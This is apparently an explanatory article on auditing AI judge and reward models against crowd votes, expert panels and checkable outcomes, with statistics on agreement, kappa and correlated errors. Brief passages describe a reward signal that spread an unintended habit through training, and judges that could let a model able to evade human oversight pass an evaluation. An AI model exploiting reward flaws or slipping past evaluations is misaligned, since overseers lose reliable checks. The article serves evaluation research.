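# Verifiable outcomes, expert panels and crowd preferences as ground truth for auditing AI judges

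## Judge models and what they are audited against

A judge model is an AI model that grades or ranks the outputs of AI models. This practice is often called "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models (LLMs) that do the grading. Companies and testing bodies use judge models because human graders cannot grade enough outputs. RAND, an American research institute, identifies the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the constraint on testing language models at scale. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the network that coordinates AI measurement work among nine countries and the European Union, describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations compare models.

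Judge models make mistakes, so the people who rely on them need a way to audit them. An auditor compares the judge's verdicts with a second set of verdicts, called the audit reference. The reference is meant to record the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each item, but it is sometimes wrong.

### What a judge model does

Some judges give pairwise verdicts, meaning they compare two outputs and pick the better one. Suppose a study tested a flood-forecasting method in a single river basin, and two AI models summarise the result. One writes "The method may improve performance in this basin"; the other writes that it improves performance in all basins. A judge asked which summary stays within the evidence should pick the first. The wording comes from *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether judges notice overclaiming.

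Other judges give a score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges this way. Each judge reads a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. It does this twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time. The software divides each score by 4 and averages the two, so a 4 and a 2 become 0.75.

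A reward model is a judge model whose numerical scores are used to train another model. The model in training produces several outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces whatever the reward model scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, this signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy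 prompt as in samples with it. This habit was harmless, but a habit of giving confident wrong answers could spread the same way if a reward signal favored it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that some of a reward model's ranking errors are harmless or even helpful to the model being trained. It also cites earlier findings that a reward model's ranking accuracy is often a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. The paper's own measure, which weights errors by their harm, usually predicts quality better, but sometimes still weakly. The accuracy of a reward model's verdicts, which an audit measures, is therefore only one factor in how the trained model turns out.

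Judges' scores also determine which models look good enough, or safe enough, to release. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that evaluations help establish whether a model could assist with sophisticated cyber attacks or evade human oversight. If the judge in such an evaluation misses a working attack, a dangerous model can pass.

### Why a second judge is not enough

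The easiest way to check a judge is to ask another judge. But the second judge may be wrong too, and a third would have to check it. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of AI agents, calls this a measurement regress. An auditor who relies only on a second judge can learn that the two models agree but hasn't verified either one.

Agreement between two models would be evidence that they are right if their mistakes were unrelated, but models often make the same mistakes. *Pramana* cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, used two judges that agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, but still had three people label a separate sample of 1,000.

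Asking the same judge again is an even weaker check, because the judge can repeat the same bias each time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers, in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, but the answer in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

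### Three kinds of reference

To stop the regress, an auditor needs verdicts that come from somewhere other than a model. They come from three places.

A crowd preference is a user's or paid annotator's choice between two outputs, made without special knowledge of the subject. For example, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer.

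An expert panel is a group of qualified people who rate the same items and whose ratings are combined by a set rule. Han and colleagues had three annotators with relevant expertise score each of 1,994 answers, then averaged the scores into a consensus.

A checkable outcome is a result that a procedure or an event determines, regardless of anyone's opinion of the output. For example, a program either passes or fails its unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run it and compare the result with the expected one. Some checkable outcomes arrive only after the judge gives its verdict, as when a judge rates two election forecasts in October and the votes are counted in November.

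The choice of reference can determine whether an audit finds a large difference between two judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, and on JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed almost equally on MT-Bench, matching the human choice 84.1% and 84.9% of the time, excluding pairs that people had called a tie. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4% and Gemini 96.4%.

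### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps: sample the items, obtain reference verdicts, obtain the judge's verdicts blind, compare the two sets, and report the errors by type. Nobody has settled the details of these steps, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

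An audit sample should resemble the items the judge will score in use. For its human check, *SciIntBench* drew 200 responses from each of five ways of phrasing a request, balanced across models and scientific fields. Agreement was lowest on requests with a hidden purpose, so a sample without them would have made the judges look better than they were.

People who supply reference verdicts should decide before they see the judge's verdict. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes how people under time pressure tend to approve the machine's answer even when it is wrong. The researchers behind *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that help to spot anomalies, considered blind scoring too laborious. They instead showed five experts the judge's score and explanation for 370 questions and asked whether they agreed. The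 experts agreed 93.8% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret because it counts the verdicts they accepted, not the ones they would have reached themselves. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), by contrast, the raters saw neither the judge's labels nor one another's, and worked from the exact prompt that the judge had received.

The judge must also give its verdicts blind, without seeing the reference verdict or any sign of which system wrote which output. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how AI search engines choose what to cite, recommends shuffling the order of the outputs and using a judge from a different model family than the system under test.

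*Comparison and errors by type.* A judge can err by passing bad work or by failing good work, and an overall agreement rate does not separate the two. *BLUEX v2* (2026) is a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers and a judge model separately marked whether answers met each point of a marking scheme, giving 200 verdicts. The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of them and with the other on 87%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Most of the judge's errors were lenient, giving credit where the reviewers gave none. The paper considers leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models. That seems fair if every model benefits equally, but in a safety test or in training, leniency is more worrying. With only 200 verdicts, the 89.5% figure has a margin of error of at least four percentage points either way.

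### Accuracy, agreement and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the correct verdict. An auditor can only compare the judge's verdicts with the reference, so measured accuracy is the share on which the two match, and mistakes in the reference distort it. For reward models, accuracy is usually calculated on pairs of responses. Each item in RewardBench, a widely used test set, contains an instruction, a preferred response and an inferior one, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) defines accuracy as the fraction of items on which the preferred response gets the higher reward.

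Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item. Neither rater counts as the authority, so the measure applies equally to two experts or to an expert and an AI judge.

Both figures can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that a judge and a reference each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail (the numbers are invented):

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Total |
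|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the ground truth on 90 of the 100 answers, passing 88 good ones and rejecting 2 bad ones. It missed the other eight bad answers, and a program that passed every answer would also have scored 90%.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It asks how far the raters got beyond the agreement that chance alone would produce:

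κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90 in the example, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Both would then pass the same answer with probability 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 and both fail it with probability 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, so p_e is 0.868. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that passes everything. By a common convention from 1977, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and values above 0.80 as "almost perfect".

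Real audits show the same effect. The two human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a person and a judge agreed slightly less often, on 93.9% of 82 items, but kappa was higher, at 0.878. The researchers had chosen those items so that the judge had passed half and failed half. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% in that sample and about 69% in *BLUEX v2*.

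The mix of good and bad answers therefore affects both raw agreement and kappa. If half the answers in the sample were bad and the judge in the table made each kind of error at the same rate as before, its raw agreement would drop from 90% to 59% and its kappa from 0.24 to 0.18. The two error rates (2% of good answers failed, 80% of bad answers passed) carry over from one sample to another.

Chance agreement explains less of some published gaps between raw agreement and kappa than it seems to. Norman and colleagues report that kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge, and attribute this to chance agreement of about one third. That is too low to explain a gap that large. With chance at one third, a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa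 seems to include them, which probably explains most of the difference. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap is about 10 points.

Correlation, another common statistic, measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with human scores, even if the scores themselves differ. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

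A good kappa on one task does not carry over to the next. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on an instruction-following dataset but 0.01 on a medical safety dataset, where many models tended to explain themselves instead of giving a verdict.

### Two senses of "independent"

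Auditors want an independent reference, and the word covers two different things.

A reference is independent of the judge under audit when neither the judge nor a closely related model influenced the reference verdicts. It is no longer independent if raters see the judge's score before giving their own verdicts, or if a model from the judge's family drafts the answer key.

A reference can also be independent of anyone's opinion when a procedure or an event determines the verdict, so that replacing the people involved would not change it.

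| Reference | Independent of the judge? | Independent of opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd preference | Yes, if voters do not see the judge's verdict | No |
| Expert panel | Yes, if the experts rate blind | No |
| Checkable outcome | Usually, but not if the judge or a related model wrote the tests or the answer key | Yes, once someone has chosen the test or the question |
| Second judge model | Doubtful, since models share many errors | No |

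A question can have an answer that does not depend on opinion, even when human opinions are the only available reference. Chen and colleagues treat whether a sentence goes beyond its evidence as a fact about the sentence and the evidence, but one that people have to read both to establish. They let human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, reasoning that using a model for this would turn the experiment into a test of a model against itself. Experts can still disagree about such a question or be wrong about it.

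Blind rating does not remove every link between people and judges. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that the two may appear to agree simply because similar biases affect both. If annotators and a judge all prefer longer and more confident answers, their agreement will be high even with blind rating. A unit test does not share this preference, because its result depends on running the code.

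## How mistakes in the reference distort an audit

Suppose an expert panel marks 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their evidence and gets 20 wrong. A perfect judge would disagree with the panel on those 20 and score 80%. A worse judge could score higher if it made the same mistakes as the panel. An audit score therefore depends on how often the judge is wrong, how often the reference is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same item.

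### When the mistakes are independent

Take a task with two possible verdicts, pass and fail. Let j be the judge's true accuracy, r the reference's accuracy, and A the share of items on which they agree. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict to give. If the judge is no more likely to slip on the items that the reference gets wrong than on any others, the probabilities multiply:

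A = jr + (1 − j)(1 − r)

Against a reference with accuracy 0.80, a judge with accuracy 0.95 scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, and a judge with accuracy 0.85 scores 0.71. Both look much worse than they are. Their order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to six. If the auditor tests each judge on its own sample, telling them apart takes about six times as many items as it would with a perfect reference.

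An auditor who knows r can solve the formula for j:

j = (A + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

For A = 0.77 and r = 0.80, this gives 0.57 / 0.60, or 0.95, as it should. The result is sensitive to r, however. If the auditor believes the reference is 85% accurate, the same score implies a judge accuracy of 0.89. If the auditor believes the reference is 75% accurate, it implies 1.04, which is impossible. At r = 0.50 the denominator is zero, because a reference no better than a coin flip contains no information about the judge.

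*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a correction of this kind in the other direction. The researchers had scored a judge against machine-made labels, and they use the correction to estimate how it would do against human labels. The two sets of labels matched on 97.5% of 3,212 samples, so the correction is small. The correction assumes that the judge matches a machine label equally often whether or not that label agrees with the human one.

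Using a single figure for r also assumes that the reference is equally reliable on good and bad work. Medical statisticians often evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that is sometimes wrong, and they use two figures instead. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For a judge that looks for bad answers, sensitivity is the share of bad answers it catches.

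In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a study that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsies in 261 patients with HIV. The cell test flagged 40 of the 62 patients whose biopsies were positive, an apparent sensitivity of 0.65. But earlier research had estimated the biopsy's sensitivity at 0.74 and specificity at 0.91, so some of those 62 patients probably had no precancerous changes. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity to 0.89, assuming the two tests err independently.

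In the same paper's simulations, this correction could produce values below zero or above one when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the condition. A safety audit in which only a few outputs are dangerous could have the same problem. The correction failed more generally when the two tests tended to err on the same patients.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the equivalent correction for AI judges audited with human labels, again assuming independence. It notes that the correction needs a source for the human error rates, and that any uncertainty about them carries over into the estimate for the judge.

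### When the judge and the reference share mistakes

Let x be the share of items on which both are wrong. Adding the two error rates, (1 − j) + (1 − r), counts those items twice, although they are not disagreements at all. The share of disagreements is therefore (1 − j) + (1 − r) − 2x, and the rest is agreement:

A = j + r − 1 + 2x

This holds whether or not the mistakes are independent. If the accuracies of the judge and the reference stay fixed, each additional item that both get wrong adds two items to their agreement. The table shows this effect for several invented judges, all audited on 100 items with a reference that is right on 80.

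| Judge | True accuracy | Items both get wrong | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Good, independent mistakes | 0.95 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Weaker, independent mistakes | 0.85 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Weaker, mildly correlated mistakes | 0.85 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Weaker, shares half the reference's mistakes | 0.85 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Copies the reference | 0.80 | 20 | 1.00 |

The judge that copies every mistake in the reference gets a perfect score and beats a judge that is right 15 points more often. Even the "mildly correlated" judge, whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.21 with those of the reference, ties with the more accurate judge.

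*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the figure of 0.21, which is the average correlation between the mistakes of pairs of judges in a set of ten. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one AI system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared mistakes. These correlations are between models, so they apply most directly when a model supplied the reference verdicts. The correlation between a judge's mistakes and those of human labellers could be lower or higher.

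A judge probably shares a substantial part of the reference's mistakes if it learned from the same kind of labels. A reward model trained on human choices learns to reproduce them. It can't easily learn a labeller's random slips, because they follow no pattern. But it can learn a bias that labellers share, such as a preference for confident answers, and an audit that uses new labels from similar people will then score the resulting mistakes as correct. Holding back test items from training stops the judge from memorising particular labels, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the labellers' bias is the same in both sets.

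The agreement rate sometimes reveals shared mistakes. If the judge and the reference make mistakes independently and the reference is better than chance, their agreement can't exceed the reference's accuracy, r, apart from sampling error. Suppose an auditor believes human labels are right 80% of the time, and a judge agrees with them 88% of the time on a large sample. Either the judge and the labels share some mistakes, or the labels are more accurate than the auditor thought.

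### What follows without assuming independence

An auditor who knows A and r but not x can still put limits on the judge's accuracy. Suppose again that the judge and the reference agree on 77 of 100 items, and that the reference is wrong on 20. On each of the 23 items where they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

The judge does best if all 20 of the reference's mistakes are among the 23 disagreements. It is then right on those 20 and on all 77 agreed items, which makes 97. It does worst if all 20 are among the agreed items, where the judge has made the same mistake. It is then wrong on those 20 and on all 23 disagreements, which leaves 57. Its accuracy is therefore somewhere from 0.57 to 0.97. In general:

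|A + r − 1| ≤ j ≤ 1 − |A − r|

The absolute values cover cases in which the reference's mistakes don't all fit into one group. For example, if A is greater than r, there are more reference mistakes than disagreements, so some of the mistakes must be shared.

The judge that scored 0.71 could have an accuracy anywhere from 0.51 to 0.91, so the two scores alone don't establish which judge is better. In cases like these, the width of the range is twice the reference's error rate, and testing more items does not narrow it. Only a better reference, or some knowledge of how many mistakes the judge shares with the reference, would narrow it.

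Once a judge's agreement with the reference (A) exceeds the reference's own accuracy (r), a higher score lowers the judge's maximum possible accuracy. If the reference is 80% accurate, a judge that scores 0.85 could be up to 95% accurate, but one that scores 0.95 can be at most 85% accurate. A judge that scores 1.00 is exactly as accurate as the reference, at 80%.

Medical researchers seldom report ranges of this kind. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles and identifies seven methods for correcting results when the reference's error rates are known. Only one gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value.

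*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) reaches a matching result for AI models graded with imperfect scores. If the scores are right on a fraction r of items for every model, they are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when the models' true results differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by a few percentage points, so the scores would have to be right more than 99% of the time to guarantee a correct ranking.

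### Judges that are better than their reference

With independent mistakes, the better judge always has the higher expected score, provided that r is above 0.5. The opposite happens if a judge is right wherever the reference is right and also gets some of the reference's mistakes right. Every item on which it improves on the reference then counts as a disagreement:

A = 1 − (j − r)

Against a reference with an accuracy of 0.80, such a judge scores 0.95 if its own accuracy is 0.85, but only 0.85 if its accuracy is 0.95. A perfect judge scores 0.80, so the audit ranks the three judges in reverse order of accuracy.

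Dorner and colleagues prove this reversal for classifiers with two possible answers, when a weaker classifier supplies the answer key. They argue that the case is realistic because earlier research found that better classifiers are mostly right wherever weaker ones are. In practice the overlap is incomplete. When they graded ten leading models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

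*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across many models. Using any one model's answers as the key overstated the accuracy of models worse than it and understated the accuracy of better ones. Worse models got credit for wrong answers they shared with the key, and better models lost credit for right answers where the key was wrong.

These experiments used models as the reference, but the algebra is the same for people. As judges become more accurate than the crowd workers or experts whose labels auditors use, a rising agreement score could mean that a judge is getting better at the task or at imitating the labellers, and a falling score is just as ambiguous.

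### Re-checking only the disagreements

Rechecking only the items on which the judge and the reference disagree, and correcting the reference where it is wrong, makes the judge look better than it should. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, illustrates the effect with an example of a new test.

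In the example, 220 people take a new test and an established one, and the two tests agree on 211 of them (95.9%). The example also gives everyone's true condition, which shows that the new test is right on 212 people and the established test on 205. Both tests are wrong on the same seven people. If their mistakes were independent, they would both have been wrong on only one or two.

Now suppose that researchers don't know the true conditions, and run a third, perfect test on the nine disagreements. It supports the new test eight times and the established test once. If they change the established test's result wherever the third test contradicted it, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. The new test's true accuracy is 96.4%, but the seven mistakes it shares with the established test still count as correct because nobody rechecked them.

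This procedure can only raise agreement, because a re-check can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would raise the figure. Auditors of AI judges introduce the same bias if they ask experts to review only the disputed items and then recalculate the judge's accuracy. Correcting an answer key only where a model's answer differs from it also introduces this bias.

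The re-check is still useful for comparing the two tests. People on whom the tests agree add equally to the accuracy of both, so the difference between the tests on this sample must be eight minus one, or seven people out of 220. But the re-check doesn't give the accuracy of either test, and the difference may not carry over to a group in which the condition is more or less common.

This practice is still used in medicine. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, published in 2026, retested only the specimens on which two tests for respiratory viruses disagreed. It then used the majority of the three results as the standard for evaluating both tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the safer approach of investigating disagreements and reporting the findings without changing the performance figures.

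Re-checking disagreements doesn't always make an estimate worse. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that mistakes in the reference usually make a new test look worse than it is, while re-checking disagreements always pushes the estimate up. The revised figure may therefore be closer to the truth or further from it. In the FDA's example it is further away, because the original 95.9% was almost right.

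They propose also re-checking some of the items on which the test and the reference agree. In an invented example with 3,000 specimens, the new test detects 90% of those that are positive on the reference test. The researchers sort the specimens into four groups by the two tests' results, check 200 random specimens from each group with a perfect test, and weight each group by its size. They estimate the new test's sensitivity at 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Without the sorting, the same precision would have taken about 1,450 checks instead of 800. The method doesn't require mistakes to be independent, but it does require correct verdicts for the sample.

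### Composite standards

Where no such source exists, researchers can estimate every rater's error rate from the pattern of their verdicts, as *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does for people and AI judges. Alternatively, they can use a fixed rule to combine several imperfect tests into one composite standard.

A composite reference must leave out the test under evaluation. Otherwise the test is partly compared with itself, and the FDA warns that the measured agreement will tend to be too high. In an AI audit, this would happen if the reference were a majority vote that included the judge's own vote.

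Adding tests to a composite reference does not necessarily make it more accurate, as *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* shows. Under a common rule, a person counts as having the condition if any test is positive. This finds more true cases but also includes every test's false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, independently of the others, two tests together flag almost 10% and three flag 14%. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, conclude that such a composite is sure to improve on a single reference only if none of its tests ever gives a false alarm and its mistakes are independent of those made by the test being evaluated. An audit that labels an answer unsafe whenever any of several raters objects follows the same rule.

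*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* recommends that typhoid researchers adopt a standard composite reference. It includes a constructed example in which a new test's true sensitivity is 80%. One existing test, A, misses half of all cases but never gives a false alarm. The new test's measured sensitivity against A alone is 80% if the two tests' mistakes are independent, but 96% if their results are moderately correlated among infected people. Against a composite of A and a second test, B, it is about 53% in both cases. The composite almost removes the effect of mistakes shared with A, but B sometimes flags people who aren't infected, and when the new test correctly gives them a negative result, it is counted as missing a case. If the new test's results are strongly correlated with B's instead, its measured sensitivity against the composite is 75%, which is closer to the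 truth only because one bias offsets the other.

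## Crowd preferences as the reference

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 and became one of the most widely cited sources of crowd votes on AI answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that visitors can type any question, see answers from two models, and vote for one of the answers, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast more than 240,000 votes.

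### From votes to a ranking

The operators first discard conversations that mention a model or its maker, since the voter may have known which model was answering. They also look for unusual voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried this check on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose inputs were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 from the second group, but missed the other 12 in that group. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that such filters target bots more than careless voters.

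Some newer arenas check their votes. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train ten chatbots and asked people to compare the chatbots' answers. They dropped any vote cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, and mixed in test pairs in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 such tests, and 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes remained after the checks.

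The Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into a ranking. It gives each model a score s, and the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the scale that most leaderboards use, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

If A scores 100 points more than B, its odds of winning are 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance. If B scores 100 points more than C, the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 3.16 to 1, or 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. The software computes the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the average can be set at any convenient number, such as 1,000.

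The formula puts all models on a single scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which voters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### When the crowd's choice is the thing to measure

If a company wants to know which of two chatbots its users will like better, the users' choice is the ground truth. An expert who thinks they chose badly is answering a different question. Scores on a test with an answer key may not predict the users' choice well either. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, came eighth of ten in the voting. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes ran out of room for an answer.

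Crowd votes also cover questions that no test designer would have thought of. Operators can collect new votes whenever models change, and a judge can't have memorised votes cast after it was trained.

Even for this purpose, the voters have to resemble the users in question. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A judge that predicts these votes well might do worse at predicting what, say, hospital staff would prefer.

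The votes are a weaker record of which answer is correct. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge samples of 160 votes without seeing the originals. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The original voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other on 90% of one sample and 79% of the other. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Voters also preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, compared with 87% and 89% for the students. Random mistakes would shift a lopsided result towards an even split in this way.

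A voter who misses a factual error has still reported a real preference, but that vote can be a false accept if an auditor treats it as a record of accuracy.

### GPT-4 and the 85% figure

Norman and colleagues trace the practice of AI judging to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). That study found that GPT-4 matched human preferences on 85% of MT-Bench verdicts, excluding ties, while two humans matched each other on 81%.

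A judge that always picks the majority's favourite can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose voters split 89 to 11 on every pair. Two random voters then agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), while this judge matches 89% of votes. If voters are instead unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two voters agree 81% of the time, and no judge can match more than 81% of votes on average. So when people agree with one another 81% of the time, the best possible judge scores between 81% and 89%, depending on how their disagreements are spread across pairs. GPT-4's score was already within that range.

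Later judges have scored about the same on MT-Bench. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 79% and 85%. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6%. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark correct answers, the same models rose from 67% to 75% to 81%. A crowd reference with this much disagreement can't show much of the progress that judges have made since 2023.

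The 85% also depends on which models wrote the answers. In the 2023 study, agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgments with Arena votes and found that they agreed on 2,298 of the 3,400 pairs (68%) where both named a winner. GPT-4.1 called a tie or judged both answers poor on only about 4% of questions.

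### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from human choices and is then used to train another model. The trained model is what matters in the end. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether crowd votes or checked answers better predict how people will rate that model. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses both.

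The crowd part has 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models. The researchers say 6,120 people cast these votes, but their appendix gives the same number of voters for a later set of 12,190 votes. The appendix also reports an average of 1.99 votes per person, which fits only the later set. Ties don't count towards a reward model's accuracy.

The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. For each prompt, one model wrote 32 responses, and the test's checker marked each one right or wrong. Since the same model wrote all 32, a reward model can't score well by recognising a stronger model's style. The researchers mostly left out prompts that the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong.

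They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. The original Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, a copy was trained to imitate the response its reward model scored highest and to avoid one of the others. The nine trained copies ran on Chatbot Arena without identifying names for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected the 12,190 votes.

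The best copy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters would prefer the best to the worst 56% of the time. The original model scored 1,178, and four of the nine copies scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

A reward model's accuracy on the crowd votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77 according to Frick and colleagues. The correctness measures predicted them less well. For average accuracy at telling right responses from wrong ones, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.60. This is weak evidence that crowd votes predict better. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared dozens of measures, some of which would correlate well by chance.

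A reward model's accuracy in reproducing the crowd's ranking of the 20 original models had almost no relation to the later scores. Ranking models is much easier than predicting individual votes. One combination of several judges matched only 69% of the votes, but its ranking correlated at 0.97 with the crowd's because many of its mistakes cancelled out across thousands of votes. Training works on one comparison at a time, so mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

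This experiment again used crowd votes as the final measure. Visitors to the same website cast both the votes used to make the prediction and the votes used to test it, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from that site. A reward model that had learned these visitors' taste for a certain style would do well on both sets of votes. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the crowd measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before. Shared taste may therefore explain a small part of the crowd measures' advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether choosing reward models by crowd votes produces more accurate chatbots.

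### Crowd and correctness scores for 17 reward models

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran 17 reward models on both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, one based on crowd votes and the other on checked answers. The published scores for the two parts have a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that an auditor could use crowd votes in place of checked answers.

Most of that correlation comes from three reward models that the researchers deliberately made bad by training them on preferences with swapped labels. Two of these scored very low on both parts, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation on their own. Among the other 14 reward models, the correlation is 0.63. The rank correlation across all 17 is 0.62.

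An audit using either crowd votes or correctness would have caught the two worst models. An audit using crowd votes alone would have passed the third, which scored 62.2% on them, exactly in the middle of the 17 models. On correctness it scored 54.5%, lower than all 14 ordinary models.

Even a correlation of 0.93 without such outliers would only mean that reward models that do well against one reference tend to do well against the other. The two references could still disagree on individual answers. Both scores could rise together because stronger language models make better reward models in general.

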